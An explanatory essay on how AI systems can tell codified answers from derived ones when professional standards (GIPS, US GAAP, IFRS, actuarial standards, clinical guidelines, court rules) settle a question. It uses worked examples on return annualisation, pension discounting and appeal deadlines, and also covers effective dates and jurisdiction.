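# How AI systems should answer questions that professional standards settle

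## Who sets the standards, and what makes them binding

Professional standards are written rules for how a profession does a particular kind of work. In accounting, investment reporting, actuarial work, medicine and law, they settle many of the questions that people now put to AI systems. For example, CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) contains rules that investment managers around the world use when they report their returns. Under provision 1.A.3, a firm may claim compliance only after it has met the standards for five years, or for its whole existence if it is younger than that. Someone who knew a lot about finance but had never seen the provision could make a decent case for three years or ten, but would have no way to work out that the rule is five.

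This is a codified answer, meaning that it is correct because a recognised body's rule makes it so. A derived answer, such as the average of a list of returns, is correct because it follows from facts, mathematics or general principles. The governing provision is the numbered paragraph that settles a codified question. The organisation that issued it counts as a standards body if a profession, a regulator or the courts treat its rules as binding or as the accepted reference. Several of the most important standards bodies are private associations that cannot make law, so the force of their rules has to come from elsewhere, which may be a statute, a regulator, a licence, a contract or a claim that a firm chose to make.

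### Investment reporting

CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, owns the GIPS standards. No government wrote them, and no general law requires firms to adopt them. CFA Institute's *Assistance to Firms Considering Compliance with the GIPS Standards* (2023) describes them as voluntary ethical principles that come from the investment industry. They developed from North American presentation standards begun in 1987. The first global edition followed in 1999, and the 2020 edition came out in June 2019. Firms comply mainly because doing so may help them win clients, who can then compare one manager's record with another's.

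The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) bind a firm once it claims compliance. The firm must then meet every applicable requirement across the whole firm, not just for one fund or strategy. Provision 1.A.8 prohibits a firm that misses even one applicable requirement from saying it is "in compliance with the Global Investment Performance Standards except for" that requirement, or from suggesting partial compliance in any other way. Software vendors and custodian banks cannot claim compliance in those roles, however well their products calculate returns, because they do not manage actual assets.

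Breaking a GIPS provision is not in itself an offence. A firm that finds a material error in a GIPS report must correct it and send the new version to any current verifier (an outside firm that checks its compliance) and to current clients who received the old version. It must also make every reasonable effort to send the correction to prospective clients who received the old version. Falsely claiming compliance carries more legal risk, because securities law usually forbids misleading investors on any subject. CFA Institute encourages regulators to consider enforcement against firms that do this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought such a case against ZPR Investment Management, a Florida adviser that had falsely advertised GIPS compliance, and a federal appeals court upheld most of the outcome in 2017. Where GIPS and the law conflict, the firm must follow the law and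 disclose the conflict in its report.

### Accounting

American companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. In 2009 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, or FASB, a private body, gathered its rules into a single Accounting Standards Codification and declared it the source of authoritative GAAP for every entity outside government. For companies that file with the SEC, the SEC's own rules are also authoritative. General acceptance no longer makes a principle part of GAAP. Older accounting literature that the board left out of the Codification lost its authority, with a few listed exceptions.

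For listed companies, accounting standards get their force from federal securities law, which gives the SEC the power to prescribe accounting methods. The SEC has relied on the FASB to write the rules since 1973, and in 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set conditions for doing so. For example, the standard setter must be a private organisation, and most of its trustees must have had no tie to a registered accounting firm in the past two years. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) found that the FASB met the conditions and recognised its standards as "generally accepted". Companies that file with the SEC must comply with them "unless the Commission directs otherwise". The SEC can therefore still reject a FASB standard, though it noted that it had rarely done so. It cited the 2003 recognition when it reviewed the FASB's funding for 2025.

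The SEC presumes that financial statements filed with it are misleading or inaccurate if they are not prepared under GAAP, "despite footnote or other disclosures", unless it has provided otherwise. This rule, in the *Form, order, and terminology* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force in August 2026. A company cannot overcome this presumption by explaining why its own method shows the business more accurately. The SEC can make the company correct its accounts and can bring an enforcement case.

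For a private company, which files nothing with the SEC, GAAP is enforced largely through the accountant's licence. Under a typical rule, in the Code of Arkansas Rules, a licensed accountant may not state that accounts conform to GAAP if they contain a material departure from it, unless the accountant can show that unusual circumstances would have made compliant accounts misleading. Accountants who break the rule risk their licence, even if the client broke no law.

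Much of the rest of the world uses International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). This board is also private, and its standards become law only where a government adopts them. The European Union does this through *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002). According to a written answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2016), the regulation applies directly to certain companies, in essence those with publicly traded securities, and requires them to prepare their group accounts under IFRS. The duty covers only standards that the European Commission has adopted, so a standard the IASB has issued may still not bind a company in Dublin.

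The IASB restricts claims of compliance much as CFA Institute does. Under paragraph 6B of the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, a company may not describe its accounts as complying with IFRS unless they comply with all the requirements. But in "extremely rare circumstances", where following a requirement would seriously mislead readers, a company may have to depart from it and then disclose that it complied except in that respect, a wording that GIPS prohibits.

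Contracts can also make standards binding. As the IASB notes in the preface to its standards, a bank loan may set limits on figures in the borrower's financial statements. A borrower that calculates such a figure under the wrong rule can fail to meet a limit, or appear to meet one it has broken. The resulting dispute is over the loan agreement and involves no regulator.

### Actuarial work

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events for insurers and pension plans. In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board writes the actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs) they follow. These standards are binding because the US actuarial organisations require their members, through a Code of Professional Conduct, to satisfy the applicable ASOPs. Under the board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013), an actuary who fails to do so has breached the Code. The Actuarial Board for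 Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints, holds hearings and can recommend discipline, but only the actuary's membership organisation can impose it. The Actuarial Standards Board states that a deviation from an ASOP should not by itself count as malpractice. Where an ASOP conflicts with the law, the law governs.

ASOPs also differ from GIPS and the accounting codes in that they rarely fix a number. The standards board expects that two actuaries can follow the same ASOP, both use reasonable methods and assumptions, and reach different results. For a pension plan's assumed rate of return, an ASOP will usually list things to consider without giving a figure. The rules on whether an actuary has to disclose a departure from the standard are codified and quite definite. ASOPs are also written broadly enough to cover new tools. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Navigating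 the Code’s Precept 3* (2026), the profession has so far considered its general ASOPs adequate for actuaries who use AI, without a separate standard.

### Medicine and law

Medical rules differ in how strongly they bind, even when the same body publishes them. Specialist societies and public agencies write clinical guidelines, which recommend tests and treatments for a given condition. These guidelines seldom bind a doctor directly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidelines for England, does not make them mandatory and leaves room for decisions that suit the individual patient. But a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent may hear a guideline as evidence of what competent care looks like, and a hospital may make following it a condition of working there. NICE also appraises individual medicines, and when it recommends one, the health service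 in England normally has a legal duty to fund it.

Payment schedules leave far less room for judgment. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors from a fee schedule that a government agency revises each year by regulation. The schedule sets a payment for each billing code, and nobody can work out the right amount by reasoning about what a consultation is worth. A doctor who bills the wrong code may have to repay the money, and one who knowingly submits false claims faces triple damages under the False Claims Act. Private insurers have their own schedules, which bind doctors by contract.

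In law, the institutions that set the rules also make them binding. Legislatures pass statutes, courts adopt rules of procedure under powers that legislatures give them, and in common-law countries the decisions of higher courts bind lower courts. A party that breaks a procedural rule can lose the whole case. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed within the judge's deadline but after the legal one. Although fairness favored accepting the appeal, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it came too late.

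### The parts of a standard

Standards from different professions have a similar structure, and someone who knows it can find the governing provision faster and misread it less often. The Codification makes the parts unusually easy to locate. As the Journal of Accountancy explained shortly before the launch, each reference has four numbers, which identify the topic, subtopic, section and paragraph. The section numbers mean the same thing throughout, so in the accounting firm Deloitte's list, section 15 is always scope, section 20 the glossary and section 65 the transition and effective dates. Paragraph 105-10-15-1 is therefore the first paragraph on the scope of Topic 105.

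**Requirements and recommendations.** In GIPS, provisions with an A in their number are requirements and use "must", while those with a B are recommendations and use "should". Provision 1.B.3 recommends that an independent verifier check the firm's compliance, but a firm that skips this may still claim to comply. "Should" is stricter in an ASOP, where it marks what is normally the appropriate practice. An actuary who does otherwise has deviated from the standard and has to make disclosures. When the standards board consulted on this definition, some actuaries objected that nobody had understood "should" that way before, but the board kept it. The board reserves "must" for cases where it expects no reasonable alternative, and it rarely uses the word, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism Counts* column (2017). A reader who applied the GIPS meaning of "should" to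 the ASOPs would mistake most of the actuarial rulebook for optional advice.

The phrase "should consider" is weaker still, because an actuary who considers the step and rejects it on professional grounds has complied. Differences in typography, however, may not affect how binding a paragraph is. The IASB gives bold and plain paragraphs in IFRS standards equal authority, although the bold ones state the main principles.

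A professional standard can define a term very differently from its ordinary meaning. Under the FASB glossary of 2009, a company is not a "nonpublic entity" if its bonds trade over the counter, even if dealers quote them only locally. Most people would still call that company private if its shares did not trade on any exchange. Definitions can also vary between standards, and the Actuarial Standards Board warns that one ASOP may define a term differently from another.

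**Scope and effective date.** A standard's scope paragraphs state which entities, transactions or services it covers. The IASB designs its standards for profit-oriented entities, and the FASB's Codification does not cover governments. Scope also determines whether a supposed exemption applies. Asked whether transactions between companies under common control are generally exempt from IFRS, the committee that interprets the standards answered in January 2018 that a standard applies to them unless it specifically excludes them. A standard becomes binding on its effective date, which is often months after publication. The Actuarial Standards Board adopted ASOP No. 1 in March 2013 for services from 1 June of that year. Drafts published for comment are not binding, even though they look much like finished standards.

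The governing provision is sometimes in an official interpretation rather than the main text of a standard. GIPS provision 1.A.4 requires a firm to also follow the guidance statements, interpretations, and questions and answers published by CFA Institute and the GIPS governing bodies, and 1.A.5 requires it to have a procedure for keeping track of new ones. The IASB goes further and counts its formal interpretations as part of IFRS.

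**Authoritative and non-authoritative material.** Every standard has a much larger body of writing that explains, teaches or criticizes it. In the United States, the FASB lists accounting textbooks and articles, widespread industry practice, its own statements of accounting concepts, and IFRS as non-authoritative. The updates that amend the FASB's Codification are not authoritative in themselves; only the amended text is. The IASB labels each piece of guidance as integral to its standards or not, and only the integral parts are mandatory. For actuaries, the appendices to an ASOP, the Academy's practice notes and journal articles are not binding.

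A standards body's published reasons for a rule are usually not binding. The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 1 Presentation of Financial Statements*, for instance, opens with a notice that it accompanies the standard but is not part of it. The reasons are good evidence of why the board chose a rule, but they cannot override it. A company that follows the reasoning to a different result has still broken the standard.

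### Answering from training and answering from a text

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further to act as an assistant. What it has learned about GIPS or the Codification is spread across those numbers. When it answers from training, which is called recall, it has no copy of the rules to consult. It may reproduce one provision word for word and garble the next in the same tone. Its training text also mixes binding provisions with textbooks, forum posts, foreign rules and old editions, and contains nothing published after the training data was collected. Alternatively, a user can paste the provision into the model's input, or a search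 program can find it in a database and add it to the question before the model answers, a method called retrieval. The search may fetch the wrong paragraph, and the model may misapply the right one, but the user can check the answer against the text the model was given.

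## Telling a codified answer from a derived one

Retrieval helps only if the system recognises that a rule settles the question, because otherwise it has no reason to search. Many such questions do not appear to be about rules. "What is the annual return on a fund that made 4% last quarter?" looks like arithmetic, and "Does this patient have high blood pressure?" seems to be about the patient's arteries.

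A simple test is whether the standards body could have ruled otherwise without making a factual or logical mistake. CFA Institute could have required new claimants to meet GIPS for six years instead of five. That might have been a worse rule, but it would not have contradicted any fact or logic, so the answer "five" is codified. The value of 1.04 to the fourth power is derived, because no standards body could have made it 1.20. The test also assumes that the body has ruled. If it could have ruled either way but hasn't, there is no codified answer, and the professional has to use judgement.

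Most professional answers contain both codified and derived steps, so the test works better on single steps than on whole answers. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) explains provision 2.A.15 with a client who gives a manager $1 million, to which the manager adds $500,000 of borrowed money. The firm must calculate its return on $1 million. If the client had borrowed the $500,000 and handed over the full $1.5 million, the firm would calculate on $1.5 million. The rule determines which amount to divide by, and the firm derives the return by doing the division. If the portfolio gains $75,000 after all costs, the return is 7.5% in the first case and 5% in the second, on the same investments.

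Not everything a standards body prints is codified. The same handbook gives a formula for converting an annual rate into a return for a shorter period. If the formula contained a misprint, readers could correct it with algebra, and the corrected version would be right regardless of what was printed. They could not use algebra to correct a misprint of the five years in provision 1.A.3.

### Rawls on rules and practices

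The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). On what he called the summary conception, a rule summarizes how past cases were decided on their merits. It saves time, and anyone may set it aside when it fits a case badly. On the practice conception, the rules define the activity itself. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because four would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball. The batter may argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but that is an argument for changing the rules and doesn't affect whether the batter is out.

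Whether a rule is codified can depend on who is asking. The Spaulding Group's *Why Don't We Annualize Returns of Less Than One Year* observes that most performance analysts have heard they should never annualize these returns. For an analyst whose firm doesn't claim GIPS compliance, this is good general advice, though there may be a reason to ignore it in an internal note that compares a three-month return with a yearly interest rate. For a firm that claims compliance, it is provision 2.A.12, and the firm must follow it even when there would otherwise be a good reason not to.

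Rawls's main point was that justifying a practice is different from justifying an action within it. If an economist showed that one country's accounting rule gives investors worse information than another's, the standards body would have a reason to change the rule, but an accountant preparing this year's accounts would still have to follow it. Rawls did not think this view was conservative, since people can still criticize a practice as fiercely as they like. A practice may also allow discretion, as when the law lets a judge choose a sentence within limits, and some standards similarly permit departures.

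Baseball is an imperfect model for professional standards, because nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball, but anyone can calculate an investment return without GIPS. Only a *compliant* return exists solely within the practice, just as an appeal can be "in time" only under a rule about time. A model can therefore calculate the return correctly and still be wrong about what a firm may report. Rawls accepted that some rules fit one conception and some the other, and expected many borderline cases.

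### Lewis on conventions

The idea that the rule might have been different comes from work on convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how a group can have a convention that nobody agreed on. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The account starts from coordination problems, in which people do best by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 if they do not.

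Under Lewis's definition, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if everyone in the group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers that everyone does so as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be another pattern they would have preferred if nearly everyone had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine described the root idea as "a certain indifference"; for example, a red light could have meant "go".

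CFA Institute says it mandates certain calculation methods so that results are comparable across firms. Investment managers as a group may gain from that, but each would like the common method to be the one that makes its own record look best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dinner problem with the same structure, in which both friends want to eat together, but one gets a payoff of 2 at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, while the other gets the reverse. A standards body can resolve a conflict like this by choosing for everyone. Lewis's theory explains why the body could have chosen differently, but its choice is binding because of the licences, contracts, laws and compliance claims behind each standard.

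Critics have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition. *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) argues that a convention is not what Lewis says it is. Seumas Miller questions whether a convention must have an alternative, using the example of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must all hunt together to catch a stag, which is worth more. Hunting stag looks like a possible convention, but hunting hares does not count as one on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter has no reason to want the others to hunt hares too. These disputes are about what the word "convention" means. They don't affect the test for codified answers, which depends only on whether a different rule would have been a mistake. A rule can pass even if no group would have settled on the alternative by itself.

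Tyler Burge's criticism has more practical use. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional. Similarly, an accountant who has only worked under US GAAP may come to think of research spending as an expense by nature, and a model trained mostly on American accounting texts could treat it the same way. The best remedy is to look for an actual alternative, such as another country's rule or an earlier edition of the same rule. An open consultation is also a clue that an answer is codified, because bodies consult on matters they could decide differently. CFA Institute's *Work in Process* page, for example, lists an exposure draft open for comment until 15 December 2026.

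Quine questioned whether anyone can separate what is true by convention from what is true for other reasons. In science, a definition can lose its special status as knowledge grows. Hilary Putnam's example was the formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed, which began as a definition in Newton's mechanics and became false in Einstein's. This is a serious problem for a general theory of truth by convention, but it matters much less for professional standards, where the standards body's authority maintains the distinction. New evidence may persuade the body to amend a provision, but the existing text governs until then.

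Codified answers can be very local. *Convention for One Thought* argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. Similarly, firms under GIPS may record interest on cash either as it accrues or when it arrives, but CFA Institute requires them to use the chosen method consistently. Provision 2.A.16 requires a firm to calculate performance according to its own written policies. The right answer for a particular firm may therefore be in an internal document that no model was trained on.

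### Rules that rest on evidence

Drug dose limits are harder to classify because evidence rules out most numbers, and someone then picks a convenient one from the range that is left. The usual maximum for paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen, is 4 grams a day for a healthy adult, or eight 500-milligram tablets. A committee could not have set it at 40 grams without making a factual mistake, because overdoses of that size can destroy the liver. But it could have chosen 3.5 grams. In 2011 the American maker of Tylenol lowered the maximum on the label of its 500-milligram product from 4 grams to 3, which shows that the same evidence can support more than one limit.

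Henri Poincaré similarly described the choice among conventions in geometry as "guided by experimental facts" but still free, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Some recent philosophers treat conventionality as a matter of degree. Cailin O'Connor, who measures how arbitrary an outcome is by how likely it was to emerge, concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". A rough measure of how conventional a professional rule is would be the range of alternatives that would not have been mistakes. That range is wide for the five-year GIPS record and much narrower for the paracetamol limit, while a multiplication has no such alternatives.

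The wording of the question decides which part of a mixed rule matters. "What is the maximum dose on this label?" has a codified answer, and 3.9 grams is wrong if the label lists 4. "Will the 4.2 grams I took yesterday hurt me?" is about a particular person's body. The limit is evidence about safety, but exceeding it does not prove that harm will follow. The risk also depends on the person's weight, liver disease, alcohol use and other medicines, so a system cannot answer the question from the limit alone.

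Some bodies revise their numbers on a regular schedule as the evidence changes. The UK's Financial Reporting Council sets the growth rates that pension providers assume when they show savers what a pension might be worth, and reviews them every year. FM magazine's *IFRS proposes accounting taxonomy changes* reported in 2023 that the council had proposed raising the rates because market conditions had changed. The rates are partly a judgement about markets, and someone could reasonably think them too high, but a provider cannot replace them with its own forecast, even if that forecast turns out to be better.

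### A 4% quarter

A fund returns 4% in three months. If it returned 4% in each of the next three quarters, 100 would grow to 100 × 1.04⁴, or 116.99, an annual return of 16.99%. That figure is derived, and it correctly answers the question "What would a year at this pace produce?"

Provision 2.A.12 of the 2020 GIPS standards reads, "Returns for periods of less than one year must not be annualized." A firm that claims compliance must therefore report a 4% quarterly return as 4%. CFA Institute prohibits the annualised figure because it regards extrapolated returns as simulated rather than actual performance. It could have allowed annualised figures with a warning, and the arithmetic would still have been correct.

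The rule also applies to periods close to a year. An archived answer in CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* concerns a firm that earned 14.6% in its first ten months, from March to December 1998, and wanted to annualise the return to nearly 18%. The firm could not annualise it and had to state clearly that the return covered only part of the year.

A firm can also break this rule by accident. Excel's XIRR function, which many firms use to calculate returns, always gives an annual rate. In one of CFA Institute's examples, a portfolio starts with $1,000,000 on 1 September 2020, receives $75,000 on 10 September and is worth $1,100,000 at the end of the month. XIRR gives 34.41%. The firm has to convert this back to a return for the 29 days between the first and last dates:

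1.3441^(29/365) − 1 = 2.38%

The formula is derived, but the GIPS standards codify the duty to use it. A model that put Excel's output of 34.41% in a GIPS report would break the standard even though its arithmetic was correct.

### Two returns for one fund

A client puts 100 into a fund, which gains 10% and grows to 110. The client then adds 100, bringing it to 210. In the next period, of equal length, the fund loses 10% and ends at 189. The client has put in 200 and lost 11.

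The time-weighted return links the returns of the two periods and ignores how much money was in the fund during each:

1.10 × 0.90 − 1 = −1%

The money-weighted return is the constant rate at which the client's payments would have grown, or shrunk, to the final value. The first 100 is invested for two periods and the second for one. If x is the growth factor for each period, then:

100x² + 100x = 189

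This gives x ≈ 0.9629, a loss of about 3.7% per period, or about 7.3% over both periods (1 − 0.9629²). The two-period loss is much larger than 1% because more money was in the fund during the bad period.

The time-weighted return shows how an amount invested at the start and left untouched would have performed. The money-weighted return also reflects when the money arrived. Both are mathematically sound and each measures something useful, so further calculation can't show which one belongs in a GIPS report.

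Provision 1.A.35 settles that. A firm must present time-weighted returns unless it controls the cash flowing in and out of the portfolios *and* the portfolios or fund meet at least one of four conditions: they are closed-end, have a fixed life, have a fixed commitment, or hold illiquid investments as a significant part of their strategy. Here the client decided when to add the money, so the firm must show −1%. A private equity fund with a fixed life, whose manager decides when to call for investors' money, may show the money-weighted figure instead. It may also show both, but provision 1.A.36 requires it to present its chosen type of return consistently.

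The length of the periods matters too. If each period is a quarter, the money-weighted loss of 7.3% covers six months, which is about 14% at an annual rate. Provision 2.A.12 does not allow the firm to report the annual rate. A system that retrieved 1.A.35 but not 2.A.12 could choose the right kind of return and still report the wrong number.

### Development spending

A company spends 10 million in one year developing a new machine. It spends the first 4 million before it can show that the project will work and pay off, and the other 6 million afterwards.

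Under IFRS, paragraph 57 of International Accounting Standard 38 requires a company to record development spending as an asset once it can demonstrate six things, including technical feasibility, an intention to finish the project, enough resources to do so and probable future economic benefits. If the company meets all six only after spending the first 4 million, it records that 4 million as an expense and the other 6 million as an asset. Under US GAAP, paragraph 730-10-25-1 of the FASB's Codification requires companies to expense research and development costs as they incur them, so the whole 10 million reduces this year's profit. Separate rules cover some costs, including those for certain software.

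This year's profit before tax is therefore 6 million higher under IFRS. If the company spreads the 6 million evenly over five years of sales, its IFRS profit is 1.2 million lower than its US profit in each of those years. Total profit and the cash spent are the same under both standards. The standards codify when spending becomes an asset, while the subtraction and the spreading of the cost are derived. Whether this machine is technically feasible is a question of fact and professional judgement that neither board can answer in advance.

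Both sides have decent arguments from first principles. Spending that will probably bring in money for years looks like an asset, but many projects fail, and managers have an obvious reason to be optimistic about their own. A model could argue either case well and still be unable to determine which treatment applies to the company in question.

### A pension payment due in 20 years

A pension plan has to pay 1,000,000 in 20 years. To find what that promise is worth today, an actuary divides it by one plus the discount rate, raised to the twentieth power:

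1,000,000 / 1.05²⁰ = 376,889

1,000,000 / 1.04²⁰ = 456,387

A one-point fall in the rate raises the liability by 79,498, or about 21%. Arithmetic alone cannot supply the rate.

Paragraph 83 of International Accounting Standard 19 requires companies to base the discount rate on market yields at the reporting date on high-quality corporate bonds that match the currency and timing of the payments, or on government bonds if there is no deep market in such corporate bonds. The IASB prescribes the source of the rate but not the figure. If suitable bonds yield 4%, the company reports 456,387, even if its managers expect the plan's investments to earn 5%.

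American states and cities follow a different rule. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets their accounting standards, generally lets them discount at the expected return on the plan's investments, as long as they project enough assets to cover the payments. At an expected return of 7%, the same promise is worth only 258,419.

Many financial economists think this is a mistake, because the value of a promise should depend on how certain the payment is, not on what the plan invests in. If they are right, the board could not have chosen its rule without error, and the test seems to give the wrong result. The economists may well have the better answer to the market question of what it would cost to hand the promise to someone else today. But the board's rule still determines the amount the city must report. An assistant that used the economists' figure instead would give a city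 treasurer accounts that break the standard.

### A blood pressure of 135/85

A nurse in a clinic measures a patient's blood pressure at 135/85 millimetres of mercury, and later readings confirm it. The 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology classes this as stage 1 hypertension, which starts at 130/80. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline sets the threshold for hypertension at 140/90 and calls the same reading "elevated blood pressure".

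A blood pressure reading is a measurement, and its link to disease is an empirical finding. The risk of heart attack and stroke rises steadily with blood pressure, without a jump at either 130 or 140. Trials can show how much treatment helps people at different levels, which can be a good reason to move a threshold. But they cannot show that hypertension really begins at 130, because the body has no such boundary. The two societies could therefore set different thresholds without either getting a fact wrong.

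If the patient had measured 135/85 at home, they would have hypertension under both guidelines, because the European guideline uses a lower threshold of 135/85 for home readings. The guidelines also differ less on treatment than on labels. For a patient who has already had a heart attack, both would normally recommend medication at this level. The label is therefore a poor guide to what the doctor should do next, and a system that reports only the label leaves out much of what a patient would want to know.

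### A 30-day court deadline

Suppose a US federal court enters judgment in a civil case on Friday 4 December 2026, and the losing party has 30 days to appeal. Counting 30 days on the calendar gives Sunday 3 January 2027.

Rule 26(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets the method for counting days, and Rule 6(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure uses the same method in the trial courts. Counting starts the day after the judgment, so day 1 is Saturday 5 December. Weekends and holidays in between are included, so day 30 is Sunday 3 January. If the last day is a Saturday, a Sunday or a legal holiday, the period runs to the end of the next day that is none of these, so the appeal is due on Monday 4 January 2027.

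The day of the week is a fact about the calendar, but the length of the period, the day counting begins and the move to Monday are all codified. The rule-makers could instead have moved the deadline back to the last working day before the weekend, which would have been Thursday 31 December because Friday is New Year's Day.

The way of counting has changed before. Under the civil rules in force until December 2009, lawyers had to leave out weekends and holidays when a period was shorter than 11 days. A 10-day period starting from Friday 4 December would then have ended on Friday 18 December. Under the current rule it ends on Monday 14 December, so a lawyer who learned the old method and never checked again would be four days late.

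A correct date does not prove that the person or model counted correctly. Someone who wrongly treats 4 December as day 1 reaches Saturday 2 January, which also moves to Monday 4 January. For a judgment entered on Monday 7 December, the same mistake gives Tuesday 5 January, but the deadline is Wednesday 6 January.

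## Finding the rule in force: date, country and population

A lawyer who still counts days by the method in force before December 2009 is using a real but outdated rule. Most professional rules apply only to certain years, certain countries and certain kinds of company or patient, so nobody can say what a standard requires without knowing all three. People often leave these facts out of their questions because they work under one set of rules every day and have little reason to mention which one.

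### One accounting standard replaces another

In December 2026, companies that use IFRS may lay out their financial statements under either International Accounting Standard 1 (IAS 1) or its replacement, IFRS 18. The IASB, which is part of the IFRS Foundation, issued IFRS 18 in April 2024. According to the Foundation's page *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, the new standard applies to annual reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies may apply it earlier. It requires two newly defined subtotals, operating profit and profit before financing and income taxes.

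Suppose someone asks in December 2026 whether a company has to report an operating profit. The answer depends on the first day of the company's accounting year, which may be more than a year before anyone reads the accounts. A company whose accounting year is the calendar year does not have to report one in its 2026 accounts, even though it will publish them in 2027, but it will have to in its 2027 accounts. A company whose year starts on 1 October can stay with IAS 1 until the end of September 2027. Either company may also have switched to the new standard early.

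The changeover also gives some years two sets of figures. *Appendix C* of AASB 18, the Australian Accounting Standards Board's version of IFRS 18, requires a company that first applies the standard in 2027 to restate its 2026 figures for comparison. The company must also reconcile each line of that year's profit or loss statement with the figure it published under the old standard. The question "What was the company's operating profit in 2026?" may therefore have two correct answers, one in the 2026 report and another in the 2027 report.

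A rule can move to a different paragraph or standard without changing in content. The IASB carried some paragraphs of IAS 1 into IFRS 18 and moved others to different standards. For example, the rule on claims of compliance with IFRS moved from paragraph 16 of IAS 1 to paragraph 6B of IAS 8, but paragraph 16 still applies to companies that have not yet switched to IFRS 18. An answer can thus state the right rule but cite the wrong paragraph for the year. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams, includes a similar case. The question specified the law in force on 1 April 2026, but a model working from memory cited two articles by the numbers they had before an amendment in March.

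Even an official text can mislead a reader who does not check the edition. The IFRS Foundation publishes two collections of its standards for 2026. *Changes in this edition* (2026) explains that the "Issued" volume includes changes that companies do not yet have to apply, while the "Required" volume contains only those with an effective date on or before 1 January 2026. A search program that finds the "Issued" volume could return next year's rule as if it were this year's. The new rule still matters for this year's accounts, because a company must disclose what it knows about the possible effect of standards that the IASB has issued and the company has not yet applied. The notes to most 2026 accounts should therefore mention IFRS 18, although it does not yet determine the layout of the accounts.

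American rules change in smaller pieces. In December 2025 the FASB issued an update to its Codification that covered 33 separate issues, most of them corrections and clarifications. Lugo reported in *US GAAP Undergoes ‘Evergreen’ Refresh, Aiming to Simplify Financial Reporting for Businesses* that the update takes effect for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and that companies may adopt it early, one issue at a time. Two American companies could therefore follow different versions of the same paragraph in their 2026 accounts and both comply. For most amendments, companies can also choose whether to restate earlier years, but they must retrospectively apply a change to how loss-making companies calculate diluted earnings per share.

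Small differences in how the boards word an effective date can matter too. A company that counts its accounting year in whole weeks might begin its next year on Sunday 27 December 2026. If it reports under US GAAP, it must apply the FASB's update from that day, but under IFRS it could wait another year before applying IFRS 18, because its year began five days too early.

### Country and type of entity

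Listed companies in the European Union could not apply IFRS 18 until the European Commission adopted it on 13 February 2026, even though the IASB had permitted early application for almost two years. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal three days later, according to the DRSC (2026), Germany's accounting standards committee. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on accounting standards, confirmed that the EU's mandatory date is the same as the IASB's.

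The United Kingdom now decides separately whether to endorse IFRS standards. The IASB issued IFRS 19, a standard on disclosures by certain subsidiaries, in May 2024, but in March 2026 a paper for the government's Financial Reporting Advisory Board (FRAB, 2026) still listed it as unendorsed in the UK.

In Australia, the date depends on the type of entity. Most entities must apply AASB 18 to years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, but for charities, other not-for-profit bodies and most pension funds the date is 1 January 2028. The AASB (2024) explained that it still had to consult on whether to modify the standard for these entities, and that it wanted them to have about as long to prepare as companies had. In August 2026, the AASB (2026) issued the modifications, which specify how not-for-profits and pension funds should apply the standard. During 2027, an Australian manufacturer and a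 charity with the same accounting year can therefore be subject to different rules on the same subject.

AASB 18 repeals the older Australian standard, AASB 101, but the repealed text still governs periods that ended before the new standard began to apply. An accountant correcting a company's 2024 accounts in 2028 will still need AASB 101, and a system that had deleted repealed standards to keep its database current could not supply it.

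American effective dates often also vary by type of company. The accounting firm KPMG's guide *Accounting standards effective dates* (2026) has separate columns for large SEC filers, smaller SEC filers, other public entities and everyone else. The December 2025 update has the same date in all four columns, but another recent update does not apply to non-public entities.

### Old law for old events

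In a legal dispute, the relevant date is usually the date of the events, which may be years before anyone asks about them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 and cost an unlisted company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so anyone who applied the current law would award the company €200,000 too much.

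For example, a tenant in Germany received notice to leave in February 2025 and objected by email. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before then the objection had to be in writing with a signature. A model trained on text from before the change would probably tell the tenant that the objection was invalid.

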